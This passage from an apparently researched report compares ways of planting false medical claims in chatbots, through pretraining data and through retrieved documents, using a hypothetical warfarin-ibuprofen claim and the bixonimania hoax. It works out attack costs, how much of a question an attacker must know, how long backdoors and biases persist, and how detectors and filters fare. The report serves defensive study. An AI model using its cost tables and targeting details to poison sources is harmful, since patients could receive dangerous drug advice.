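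Their second estimate, which concerns Wikipedia, is more relevant to medicine. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and many developers train on those instead of the live site. If a snapshot captures a false edit, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live article an hour later. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but calculated from the timing of past edits and corrections that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English articles. The share was higher in 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, with a maximum of about 25%.

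A single attempt on Wikipedia has about a one in 15 chance of success (6.5%), far better than the one in 750 for a page in the comment estimate. But Wikipedia has only a handful of articles that discuss warfarin and ibuprofen together, so an attacker couldn't place 250 documents on the subject there, let alone 2,000. The 6.5% is also an average over all articles, and those on popular drugs presumably have more volunteers watching them. Carlini and colleagues expect that blocked accounts and limits on editing would keep any real attack well below their estimate.

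### Getting it into the documents a system searches

Anyone can publish on the open web, so the main difficulty is getting a search system to choose the false page over others. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested this with a subject on which he had no competition. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes a tip that changing chatbot answers could be as easy as publishing an article on one's own website. He published one praising his talent for eating hot dogs, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini accepted it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that this took about 20 minutes and that the topic was easy to dominate because hardly anybody searches for it.

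Bixonimania had the same advantage, because Osmanovic Thunström had just invented the word and no genuine page mentioned it. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts appeared on 15 March 2024, and the two fake studies followed on 26 April and 6 May. Any chatbot that described the condition before 26 April could only have relied on the blog posts. A false claim about warfarin would compete with pages from hospitals, regulators and drug makers, and neither case shows what it would cost to outrank those pages.

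A study that involved no attack provides better evidence on a real medical subject. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes how Jeremy Snyder and his colleagues asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from five cities and collected 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4%, or about two per answer, led to businesses selling treatments, and only 3.7% led to governments and other public institutions.

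The clinics publish web pages to attract patients, and the chatbots cited those pages. As far as anyone knows, the clinics did not intend to corrupt a language model. The questions were about stem cells, but 17.3% of the commercial links led to businesses that offered a behavioural therapy for autism. Snyder and his colleagues believe that these clinics wrote about stem cells purely to appear in more searches. That is plausible, but the clinics might also have been answering questions from patients' parents.

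The study counted who ran the linked pages, not how many answers contained a false claim, so the 23.4% measures access and is little evidence of harm. Still, it shows that access to a chatbot's sources can cost a business almost nothing beyond its normal marketing. The rate ranged from 53% of links for Meta's Llama and 28% for Gemini to 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. An attacker's costs would therefore depend heavily on which chatbot patients use, and a provider can evidently raise them a lot.

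Getting into a collection like PubMed costs more, because a journal has to accept the paper first. No study appears to have measured that cost for a deliberately false paper. Bixonimania got partway in for free when a peer-reviewed article cited one of the fake studies, but an attacker can't arrange for someone else to make that mistake. The retrieval experiments on PubMed don't measure the cost of getting in either. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* reports high success rates for passages the researchers added to their own copy of the corpus, so those rates apply only to an attacker who has already got in.

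The cost of attacking a closed hospital collection depends almost entirely on who the attacker is. An employee or supplier who can already add documents pays next to nothing. An outsider might get a false statement into clinical notes. Patil and colleagues mention such notes as a way for hidden instructions to reach a model, but nobody seems to have measured how often this would work. An average cost across insiders and outsiders would mean little, since an outsider might be unable to place the same five passages that an insider could add for a cent.

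### Knowing the target

A retrieval attack works best when the attacker knows the question in advance. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the question an attacker needs to know.

One experiment used 623 questions from two collections, SciFact (about 5,200 scientific abstracts) and NFCorpus (about 3,600 documents on medicine and nutrition). The search system combined keyword matching with a simple measure of similar meaning. For each question, the researchers planted documents that contained either the whole question or only some of its words, and checked whether at least one reached the top ten results. When the planted text contained the whole question, one document was enough to reach the top ten for every SciFact question and for 89% of the NFCorpus questions.

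Partial knowledge also helped the attacker considerably. The table covers the 162 SciFact questions that had at least eight informative words, with five planted documents per question.

| Words known to the attacker | Average share of the question's informative words | Questions with a planted document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Two, chosen at random | 20% | 40% |
| Four, chosen at random | 40% | 90% |

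Two words were enough for 85% of the questions in NFCorpus. Sung and colleagues point out that these questions contain only about 2.5 informative words on average, so an attacker with two words often has the whole question. Many patients' questions are probably just as short. Someone who asks about ibuprofen and warfarin uses few other informative words, and any text about the combination will contain both names. An attacker planting a claim about two named drugs may therefore need almost no extra effort to know what the target question will contain.

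Sung and colleagues tested only retrieval, so their results don't show how many answers would have changed. Both collections were also tiny compared with PubMed or the web. They tested a more modern embedding model too, but only with the whole question, and a planted document reached the top ten every time.

An attacker who plants misinformation in training data doesn't need to know the patient's wording, because a model can apply what it has learned to questions phrased in other ways. The attacker would benefit from knowing which crawls the developer uses, how it filters them and how much of the result it trains on. Commercial developers mostly keep these details private, but developers of fully open models publish them, and Graf and colleagues note that an attacker could use them. They also expect models for languages with less text on the web to be at greater risk, because an attacker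 could more easily saturate the web in those languages.

### Waiting

An attacker who plants text for retrieval can test whether it worked by asking the chatbot a question. Osmanovic Thunström did this with bixonimania, a condition she invented. When she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screen time. An attacker who got that result could write another page and try again the following week.

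An attacker who plants text in training data can't check whether it worked until a new model comes out, and a failure could have many causes. For example, the text may never have reached the corpus, there may have been too little of it, or later training may have weakened its effect. Without knowing the cause, the attacker can't tell what to change and would have to plant far more text than seems necessary to be reasonably confident of success.

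The wait helps the attacker in one way, because developers keep using old datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired addresses and logged the requests for images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, including downloads of years-old collections.

### One false claim by both routes

Take the claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and suppose that the attacker has no inside access. On the training route, the attacker posts comments. Those in the HALFLIFE estimate average 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, whereas the documents in the backdoor study averaged 1,680 tokens. It makes a great difference whether the attacker needs 250 documents of any length or the same amount of text. The lowest dose in the Alber study, for example, works out as follows:

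1.05 million tokens ÷ 50 tokens per comment = 21,000 comments in the corpus

21,000 ÷ 0.0395 ≈ 530,000 comments posted

At 0.13% per page, this means trying about 16 million pages. The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions and estimates the cost of writing the pages at the rate Alber and colleagues paid, about $3.30 per million tokens.

| Route and assumption | Texts that must reach the data | Texts to publish | Cost of writing |
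|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 250 documents of any length | 250 comments | 6,300 | About $1 |
| Training: as many tokens as 250 backdoor documents | 8,400 comments | 210,000 | About $35 |
| Training: as many tokens as the lowest Alber dose | 21,000 comments | 530,000 | About $90 |
| Training: the same dose as a share of LLaMA 2's corpus | 400,000 comments | 10 million | About $1,700 |
| Retrieval from the open web | 5 articles | 5, if the search returns them all | About 1 cent |
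| Retrieval from a closed hospital collection | 5 articles | 5, plus access at an unknown price | About 1 cent |

Writing 10 million comments would cost less than a used car. The main expense on the training route is posting them, and nobody has published a price for that. The HALFLIFE estimate leaves out the cost of dealing with moderators, blocked accounts and spam filters.

The 250-document assumption is almost certainly too favourable to the attacker, since a claim about warfarin, unlike a nonsense trigger, has to compete with true text. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 1 million to 5 million tokens to plant a false claim, which is equivalent to 20,000 to 100,000 comments in the corpus. But counting tokens may exaggerate what the attacker needs. A 37-word comment can state the claim as clearly as a 600-token article, and if the number of statements matters more than the amount of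 text, a few thousand comments might be as effective as a few thousand articles, though no experiment has compared them.

The retrieval figures also assume conditions that favor the attacker. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, five planted passages per question were enough because the researchers put them directly into the corpus and the system ranked passages by similarity alone. A web search engine also ranks pages by factors such as a site's reputation, which five new pages wouldn't have. An attacker might have to pay for that reputation or publish on a site that already has it.

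The two routes also differ in their effects. In the Zou study, five planted passages changed more than 90% of the targeted answers in a basic retrieval system. The lowest dose in the Alber study made roughly one more generated passage in twenty harmful, and its false articles were about vaccines in general. But a training attack could affect every system built on the poisoned model, including hospital systems that never search the web, while a false web page affects only the systems that retrieve it. If a popular model absorbed the false claim, a training attack might cost less per misled patient, despite the much larger outlay.

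### Which route researchers consider more pressing

Patil and colleagues write that, for deployed systems that retrieve documents or act as agents, the risk at the point of use is "often more pressing than data poisoning". The risk they have in mind is hidden instructions that change a model's behaviour, though their point is sometimes relevant to false facts too. An instruction can make a system take an action or reveal a record, which a false sentence about warfarin can't do. They are also writing for hospitals, which can control what their systems retrieve but can do very little about how a supplier trained its model. They offer no measurements to support the ranking.

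Graf and colleagues argue that pretraining deserves more attention than it has received, because nobody can read through a corpus of that size and removing a planted behaviour may require retraining the model from scratch. They don't compare pretraining with retrieval, so they don't contradict Patil and colleagues. They are judging how bad it would be if something went wrong during training, while Patil and colleagues are judging what is likely to go wrong in a system that is already running.

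For a single false drug claim, the evidence on cost favours Patil and colleagues' ranking when the system searches the open web. A handful of pages can be enough, at least on subjects with few good sources, and the attacker can keep adjusting them. The ranking is much less certain for a hospital system that retrieves only from the hospital's own checked documents. An outsider cannot easily add text to those documents, but the model was still trained mostly on public web pages, where the outsider can publish.

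## How long the false claim lasts

The effort an attack takes also depends on how often the attacker has to repeat it. A false claim planted in training data has to survive the rest of training before it can reach patients, but it can then last as long as the model stays in use. Patients see a false claim sooner if it is in a retrieved document, but it can disappear as soon as the page goes offline or better pages outrank it.

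### Clean training after the poison

Training on clean text after planted text adjusts the same weights, so it might gradually remove the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues tested this on the half-trained copy of Pythia that they had taught to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the model switched almost every time, they trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate fell slowly.

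Souly and colleagues found that how quickly the backdoor faded depended on how they had mixed the planted text with clean text beforehand. All three mixtures they tested began with near-perfect success. One then fell faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. Because they compared only three mixtures, they don't draw a conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

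The test covered only a small part of a normal training run. The halfway copy of Pythia had already processed 71,000 batches, one per step, so it had about as many still to go:

1,700 ÷ 71,000 ≈ 2.4% of the remaining training

Even 3,000 steps would be only about 4%, so the experiment shows that the backdoor starts to fade but not whether any of it would remain at the end of training. Fading is less of a problem for an attacker on the open web, because planted pages end up scattered through the corpus and the model keeps training on them until the end. When Souly and colleagues scattered 250 poisoned documents at random, the gibberish backdoor still worked at the end of pretraining.

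A false claim about warfarin would probably fade faster than a backdoor during further training on clean text, because that text includes the correct warning but never the backdoor's trigger. Nobody appears to have measured this for a medical claim.

### Fine-tuning into a chatbot

The next obstacle for the attacker is the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested whether four attacks could survive it, using models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters. One attack made the model write gibberish after a trigger, one made it reveal its hidden instructions, one made it comply with harmful requests, and the last, which they called belief manipulation, biased it towards chosen claims or products.

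Zhang and colleagues planted text that made up 0.1% of the models' pretraining data, then tuned the models to be helpful and harmless. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after this tuning. The attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not, perhaps because safety training has the model practise refusing exactly those requests. The gibberish attack persisted even when the planted text was only 0.001% of the data.

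Of the four attacks, belief manipulation is the closest to medical misinformation. Graf and colleagues tested it with three pairs of rival companies from the Zhang study, including Pfizer and Moderna. They pretrained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, then tuned them on chat and safety examples that contained no planted text. Planted text made up 0.1% of the poisoned models' pretraining tokens. The table shows how much more often each poisoned model preferred the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did.

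| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Pretraining had biased all five models about equally, but the larger ones lost much more of the bias during fine-tuning. Both findings are averages over the three pairs of companies, so they don't show the result for the vaccine makers separately.

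The exact shares of the bias that remained are uncertain. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was still 2.3 points more biased than its clean counterpart, compared with 2.6 points for a hundred times as much planted text. The 2.3 points are 21% of the original effect, so the often-quoted "under 15%" holds only for the highest dose. Each score also rests on just 20 test comparisons per pair of companies, so gaps of two or three points could well be chance. The results support the conclusion that little of the bias remained in the larger models, but they can't show whether it was 5% or 20%.

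The layout of the planted text also made some difference. Most of the tests used text laid out as an exchange between a user and an assistant, which few web comments resemble. When Graf and colleagues planted the same claims as plain prose, about half the effect remained after tuning in the smallest model and none in the largest. They tested the base models in the layout of the planted text and the tuned models in a chat layout, so part of the loss for plain prose may come from the change of layout. That change can't be the main cause, though, because the effect of text already laid out as a chat shrank nearly as much in the larger models.

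### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as lasting. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an effect was still measurable after fine-tuning, while Graf and colleagues calculated how much of it remained. If a bias falls from 19 points to 2.6, it has lasted by the first standard, provided the test can detect it, but has mostly disappeared by the second.

The two teams also tuned their models differently. Graf and colleagues tuned every model size the same way, with two passes over the same collection of examples. A different procedure might remove more or less of the bias, and a commercial developer's would differ from both teams'.

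It isn't clear why the larger models lost more. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so the same fine-tuning may simply have changed them more. Another possible explanation is repetition. The team planted only 40 short texts for each pair of companies and repeated them until they reached the chosen poison rate. For the largest model, at roughly 50 tokens per text, this means

1.3 billion × 40 × 0.001 = 52 million planted tokens

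52 million ÷ 50 ÷ 40 = 26,000 readings of each text

Repetition doesn't seem to explain the trend, although a preference learned from 40 sentences might be shallower, and so easier to lose, than one learned from thousands of different articles. The smallest model was trained on each text only about 1,300 times. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the largest model was trained on each text about 2,600 times, much closer to the smallest model's count, and it still kept only 18% of the bias, compared with 40% for the smallest. It also isn't safe to assume that the trend continues, since Zhang and colleagues found lasting effects in a range of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

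The content of later training probably matters as much as the size of the model. Fine-tuning examples directly oppose compliance with harmful requests but never contain a secret trigger. Medical claims would fall at different points between these extremes. A developer's examples may well include sound answers to questions about vaccine safety, but they are much less likely to cover a rarely prescribed drug. A false claim about such a drug may therefore be more likely to survive, though neither study tested one.

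An attacker who poisons the last round of fine-tuning mostly avoids the weakening that later training can cause. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained harmful prescribing into GPT-4o after OpenAI's own tuning, so that tuning could not weaken it.

### After release

Once a developer releases a model, its weights stay the same until someone trains it again, so a false claim still present at release does not fade further. It lasts until the developer withdraws the model or, where a hospital runs its own copy, until the hospital replaces it, which could be years later.

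Pretraining a new model from scratch discards the old weights, but the new training data may include the same planted text because developers reuse old datasets. A planted comment is unlikely to get through a developer's filters, but if it does, it will probably get through again whenever the developer applies the same filters to the same crawl. The false claim could then return in the next model without further effort from the attacker. A hospital that moves to a new public model can also bring a false claim back by tuning the new model on the same poisoned examples.

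A false claim can also pass from one model to the next through text that older models write. Developers use language models to write or rewrite some of their training text, and a false statement in that output becomes training data for the new model. How often this happens with medical claims is unknown.

### While the passage stays in the index

A false passage in a retrieval system reaches the model in full for as long as the index contains it and it ranks among the top results for the patient's question. A hospital that installs a new model but keeps its document collection also keeps the false passage.

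An index is a stored record of documents, so it can lag behind them. In *Confirmed*, Solis, a search consultant, describes publishing a new page on her website and then asking ChatGPT about it with web search switched on. ChatGPT searched for the page's address and could not find it. Solis concludes that ChatGPT's answers rely on Google's snippets, the short extracts that appear under each search result. She tested only one page on one site, but the result shows that a new page isn't always available to a chatbot at once. Corrections are presumably delayed too. After a site owner corrects a false statement, a system that relies on stored extracts may keep using the old wording until a crawler revisits the page.

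A page can remain available to a language model even after its owner deletes it. Lasso (2025), a security company, reported that Microsoft's Copilot could reach private collections of code on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, through copies kept by the search engine Bing. According to Lasso's research post in the AI Incident Database, the company extracted 20,580 collections this way, and the problem affected 16,290 organisations. Owners had deleted some of the collections that Copilot could still reach.

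By December 2024, Microsoft had stopped linking to Bing's stored copies of pages in its search results, but Copilot could still access them, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft reportedly told Lasso that this was acceptable. The exposed material was code, and Microsoft may have changed the system since, but a deleted health page could stay in a chatbot's answers in the same way, at least until the search engine discards its copy.

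Hospitals can have the same problem with their own files. After someone corrects a document, the system keeps retrieving the old passages until the software processes the document again and updates what it stored. If staff add a revised guideline as a new file and leave the old one in place, the system can retrieve either. If a clinician pastes a false statement from one patient note into another, the copy will still be searchable after someone corrects the first note.

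### Newer documents

On the open web, a false page can drop in search results without anyone acting against it, because other people publish pages that better match the same question. This would happen quickly for a subject such as covid-19 vaccines, where new pages appear all the time. A false page about a rare disease might stay near the top for years.

Some systems may also favour recent text. In *I Found It in the Code, Science Proved It in the Lab*, Metehan reports finding a setting in ChatGPT's configuration that takes a document's freshness into account. This is weak evidence, because the name of a setting is little guide to its effect. He also describes an experiment at Waseda University in which researchers attached artificial publication dates to search results and gave them to seven language models. He reports that the models favoured results with newer dates.

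Such a bias would reduce the influence of a false page sooner if its author stopped updating it, because newer pages would overtake it. But the dates in the Waseda experiment were artificial, so the models were responding to a label that anyone can change. An attacker who updates the date on a false page every month could keep it ahead of an older and better source, such as a five-year-old guideline that is still correct.

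### Which route carried bixonimania?

The invented eye disease bixonimania stayed in chatbot answers for about two years. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how training data works, and in her interview with Scientific American she attributes the result largely to Common Crawl. She also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet, but she describes no test to distinguish its effect from that of training data.

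Given the dates, the earliest answer is much more likely to have come from retrieval than from training data. The Greek newspaper *To Vima* dates Copilot's description of the disease to 13 April 2024, before either of the fake studies appeared.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Two blog posts mention bixonimania |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot describes it as a relatively rare condition |
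| 26 April 2024 | The first fake study appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The second fake study appears |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT calls it probably made up, then real a few days later |
| April 2026 | *Nature* reports the hoax, and Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT say it isn't a real disease |

Copilot's answer came 29 days after the blog posts, which left a developer very little time to train a model on them and release it. Copilot could search the web with Bing, which takes seconds.

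The small amount of text is also evidence that the chatbots didn't learn the claim through training. Osmanovic Thunström says she did not attempt a mass campaign. She expected the blog posts to be too few to show up at all, and was surprised when chatbots picked them up immediately. Even the gibberish backdoor needed more than 100 planted documents.

Some answers may have come from neither training data nor retrieved documents. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that people got some answers by asking about bixonimania by name and others by asking about discoloured eyelids and blue light. A model may make up a description for a name it has never encountered, and Copilot's "intriguing and relatively rare condition" would fit almost any disease. This explains Gemini's answer less well, because it attributed the condition to blue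 light, which nothing in the name suggests.

It is harder to tell whether the later answers came from training data or retrieved documents. By 2025 the fake studies had been online for months, so a newly trained model could have learned about the disease from them. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, reports that ChatGPT reversed its answer within days in March 2026. Retraining is unlikely to have caused so quick a change. It may have been random variation in wording, or the model may have searched the web one time and not the other. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* describes chatbots as inconsistent about when they search, so a user often can't tell where an answer came from.

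A fairly simple test would have been to ask a chatbot about the disease with web search switched off and no hints in the question. If it still described the disease correctly, including the blue light, the claim would have to be in its weights. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so how the claim reached the chatbot remains unproven, although retrieval is the best explanation for the answer of 13 April.

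The way the claim disappeared doesn't settle the matter either. In April 2026 Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reported that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT didn't mention bixonimania when asked about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes. That is weak evidence of a change, since Osmanovic Thunström had got the suggestion only after ruling out more common conditions. It is stronger evidence that all three chatbots said the disease wasn't real when asked about it directly. Web searches could explain the change, because by then they would have returned news stories about the hoax as well as the fake studies. But newer models could also explain it, and Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* cites Google as saying that the earlier answers came from older ones.

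### From search results into training data

An attacker can use both routes with a single false page. A chatbot may retrieve the page within weeks, and a crawler may save it for a training run that starts months later. If the site owner then deletes the page, retrieval ends once the page is also gone from the index and any stored copies, but a model that has already learned the claim keeps it. For example, the preprint server has taken down both bixonimania studies, but it can't remove them from crawls made while they were online.

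The few pages that are enough for retrieval would normally be far too few to affect training. But retrieval can increase their number, because someone who reads a false answer may repeat it in a forum post or an article, which a crawler can also collect. A claim that began on a handful of pages could in principle spread to hundreds this way. The peer-reviewed paper that cited bixonimania added a more respectable source to the original four, and Osmanovic Thunström believes it made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, though she doesn't describe a test of this.

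Corrections reach models the same way false claims do. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page and much press coverage, nearly all of it about the hoax, so models trained from now on will probably learn that the disease is fictitious. A false claim about warfarin would get no such coverage unless somebody noticed it, and until then only the existing warnings would counter it.

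## What a defender can see

A hospital that runs its own retrieval system can log the passages retrieved for every answer. If the system wrongly tells a patient that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a pharmacist can look for the claim in those passages. If the model learned the claim in training, there is no such record, because the model's weights don't show where a sentence came from.

A defender needs a log from the retriever to see reliably which documents a chatbot used, because the model may have made up the references in its answer. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put health questions to five chatbots in February 2025 for an audit in *BMJ Open*, summarised by HealthDay (2026). The references had a median completeness score of 40%, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list.

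Planted passages can also leave traces inside the model that retrieves them. As a model writes, its attention determines how much each part of the input influences the next word. According to *When Context Bites* (2026), a model given genuine passages spreads its attention over the relevant ones, while a model under attack concentrates on the planted ones. The model under attack also tends to assign higher probabilities to the words of a poisoned answer, so high confidence doesn't indicate that an answer is accurate. The paper's planted passages were optimised to sway the model, so ordinary misinformation may not leave the same trace. A hospital would also need access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial providers don't usually offer.

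### Filters on training data

Before training, a developer can still read planted text and search for it. But the usual filters don't check whether a page is true, and in the test by Graf and colleagues they kept pages with planted comments almost as often as unaltered ones. At those rates, if one page in 1,000 contained planted text before filtering, about one in 1,300 would afterwards.

Lists of suspicious words are unlikely to do much better. In the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues suspect that many AI safeguards depend too heavily on alarming vocabulary. Developers can often list words that appear in online abuse, but a false article about a drug uses much the same words as a true one. Filters that reject text with high perplexity may catch gibberish, but *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) notes that fluent planted documents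 weaken them.

A filter that compared medical claims with a trusted source might work better, though nobody appears to have published a test of one on pretraining data. Such a filter could be useful even with many false alarms. Suppose it caught 90% of planted text and wrongly rejected 1% of everything else. If an attacker had poisoned 0.001% of LLaMA 2's 2 trillion training tokens, the filter would remove 18 million planted tokens and 20 billion genuine ones. Developers already discard most web pages, so losing another 1% would matter little. But the genuine text it removed might mostly be new findings that contradict older sources.

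Developers can also judge text by its source. Alber and colleagues classified 15 of The Pile's 22 collections as stable. A developer who used only collections like these would exclude most of what an outsider could plant, but would also lose most of the text in a corpus like Dolma 3, which consists almost entirely of web pages.

### Distance from clean passages

The operator of a retrieval corpus has much less text to check and can compare each new passage with trusted ones. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* proposes a detector that does this. The operator first collects an anchor set of clean passages related to the questions that need protection. The detector measures how far a new passage's embedding is from those of the anchors and flags the passage if the distance is too great.

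A simpler detector would look only at an embedding's length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. This works badly because it ignores direction. Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the anchors centre on (10, 0). The anchors' first number typically falls within 3 above or below 10, and their second within only 0.5 above or below 0.

| New passage | Embedding | Length | Ordinary distance from the centre | Squared distance, scaled by the anchors' spread |
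|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | (13, 0) | 13 | 3 | (3÷3)² + (0÷0.5)² = 1 |
| Planted | (10, 3) | 10.4 | 3 | (0÷3)² + (3÷0.5)² = 36 |

Both passages are equally far from the centre by ordinary distance, and by length the genuine one looks more unusual. Scaling by the spread exposes the planted passage, because the anchors hardly ever vary in its direction. The numbers in real embeddings also vary together, and the general formula, called the squared Mahalanobis distance, allows for this:

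s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new embedding, μ is the average of the anchor embeddings, and Σ is a table of how the anchors' numbers vary, separately and together. Each embedding has hundreds of numbers, so an anchor set may be too small to estimate the whole table reliably. The researchers therefore mixed in a second table that assumes equal spread in every direction. Detection rates stayed between 95% and 99% as they raised its share from 0.1% to 20%.

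With the retrievers MedCPT and SPECTER, checking vector length caught fewer than half of the planted passages, while the new detector caught over 98%. With Contriever, both methods caught more than 95%. Contriever produces longer embeddings for longer texts, and the planted passages differed in length from the genuine ones, so its vector lengths probably just reflected the amount of text.

The detector achieved these near-perfect rates on passages that each combined a question with a separate, usually non-medical text. Few textbook passages look like that, so the detector may have responded to how the planted passages were constructed rather than to false claims in them. It also caught more than 95% of the passages from the attack by Zou and colleagues. Those passages do make relevant false claims, but the paper describes their construction as similar.

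A more natural falsehood could be much harder to detect, because an embedding reflects a passage's subject more than its truth. When Alber and colleagues used embeddings to look up medical facts, their embedding models tended to match a negative statement, such as that a drug does not treat a disease, with its positive counterpart. A passage that calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin might therefore lie close to a genuine warning and well within the spread of the anchors. Nobody appears to have tested the detector on passages like this. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns more generally that classifying documents by their embeddings alone risks misjudging planted documents and losing relevant ones.

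The detector also raises false alarms. The researchers set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the anchors' own distances, so the detector flags about 5% of clean anchor passages by design. At that rate, it would flag about 100,000 of the two million PubMed abstracts in their corpus. The true number might be higher, since many abstracts cover subjects that the anchors don't.

The operator also has to know which questions to protect. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (2026), a feasibility study, explores a defence that doesn't require knowing the attacker's question. A model summarises the retrieved documents, and the defender checks for unusual activity inside the model.

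### Comparing passages with one another

Other detectors compare documents with one another, without an anchor set. In 896 of the 900 cases of poisoned retrieval that *GuardRAG* (2026) examined, the planted passages lay closer to each other than to the genuine ones, probably because an attacker's passages all make the same claim. The pattern became clearer as the number of planted passages rose, and it may not be detectable when there are very few. *CleanBase* (2026), a detector that also relies on similarity between planted documents, gave no protection when there were two or fewer per question.

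Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found the opposite weakness in a detector that relies on retrieval scores. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector blocked 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim when one retrieved passage was planted, but none when five were. One likely reason is that a single planted passage has an unusual score compared with the genuine passages around it, but when all five are planted there are no genuine passages to compare them with.

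These counts include answers that mentioned the claim only to reject it. In the same study, with one planted passage and no defense, 60 of 100 answers to HotpotQA questions contained the attacker's claim, but a language model judged that only 35 endorsed it and was unsure about another nine.

Some detectors have done much better. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) combines three filters, which remained highly effective after GPT-4 or human annotators reworded the planted texts. The detector in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) caught 97% of planted passages with no false alarms. But it seems to have missed the other 3% because they closely resembled genuine passages, and in medicine a misleading report can differ from a genuine one by a few words.

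How easily a planted text stands out also depends on the subject of the corpus. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) points out that words typical of a computer attack are rare in general text but common in documents about security. Likewise, the words in a false claim about warfarin are all ordinary in a medical corpus.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested seven filters on its planted X-ray reports. The table shows, for five of them, how often the system still retrieved at least one planted entry for a question.

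| Filter | In the top result | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 76% |
| Remove unusual or repetitive clusters of text | 33% | 76% |
| Remove text with high perplexity | 31% | 74% |
| Remove outliers among the retrieved entries | 30% | 74% |
| Remove entries with very high similarity scores | 25% | 70% |
| Remove entries whose image and text don't match | 30% | 58% |

The paper describes the rates as largely unchanged. This is fair for most of the filters, but the last one cut the top-five rate by 18 percentage points. That filter works only when each text comes with an image, so it wouldn't help a hospital with an ordinary collection of guidelines and papers.

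### Can experts spot the planted texts?

The same study asked two volunteers, both PhD candidates in medicine, to find the planted texts in a pool of 200. The number planted was 2, 5, 10 or 20. The researchers scored the volunteers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really were planted) and recall (the share of planted texts that the reader flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

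When two texts were planted, the volunteers' average F1 score was 0.087, where 1 is perfect. Someone who flags 21 texts and finds one of the two planted ones would get the same score, with a precision of 1/21 and a recall of 1/2, though the volunteers' individual results may have looked different.

Experts' scores fell when planted texts were rare, and the paper concludes that this is when experts struggle most. But the texts may not have been any harder to recognise. The last column below is calculated for a hypothetical reader who catches 60% of planted texts and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones, however rare the planted texts are.

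| Planted texts among 200 | Volunteers' average F1 | F1 of the imaginary reader |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 10 (5%) | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 5 (2.5%) | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 2 (1%) | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A reader whose skill stayed constant would have produced nearly the same scores. False alarms stay at around 20 while the number of planted texts shrinks, so precision falls sharply. The volunteers had some ability to spot planted texts, since flagging all 200 texts would have scored only 0.18 with 20 planted and 0.02 with two. But in a real library with a planted share well below 1%, even a fairly skilled reader would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

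Two readers are far too few to show how doctors in general would do. With only two planted texts, finding the second would have doubled the score of the reader in the example. The volunteers also knew they were looking for planted texts, which hospital staff normally wouldn't. On the other hand, they apparently judged the texts without the X-rays, and a radiologist who had the image might notice that a report exaggerated a shadow on the lung.

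### Checking the finished answer

A defender can also check the model's output without examining its sources. This works the same way whether a claim came from training data or a retrieved passage. Alber and colleagues built such a check around a knowledge graph, a database of concepts joined by labelled relationships. They used BIOS, a graph that software had compiled from PubMed's papers and abstracts, and reduced it to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships.

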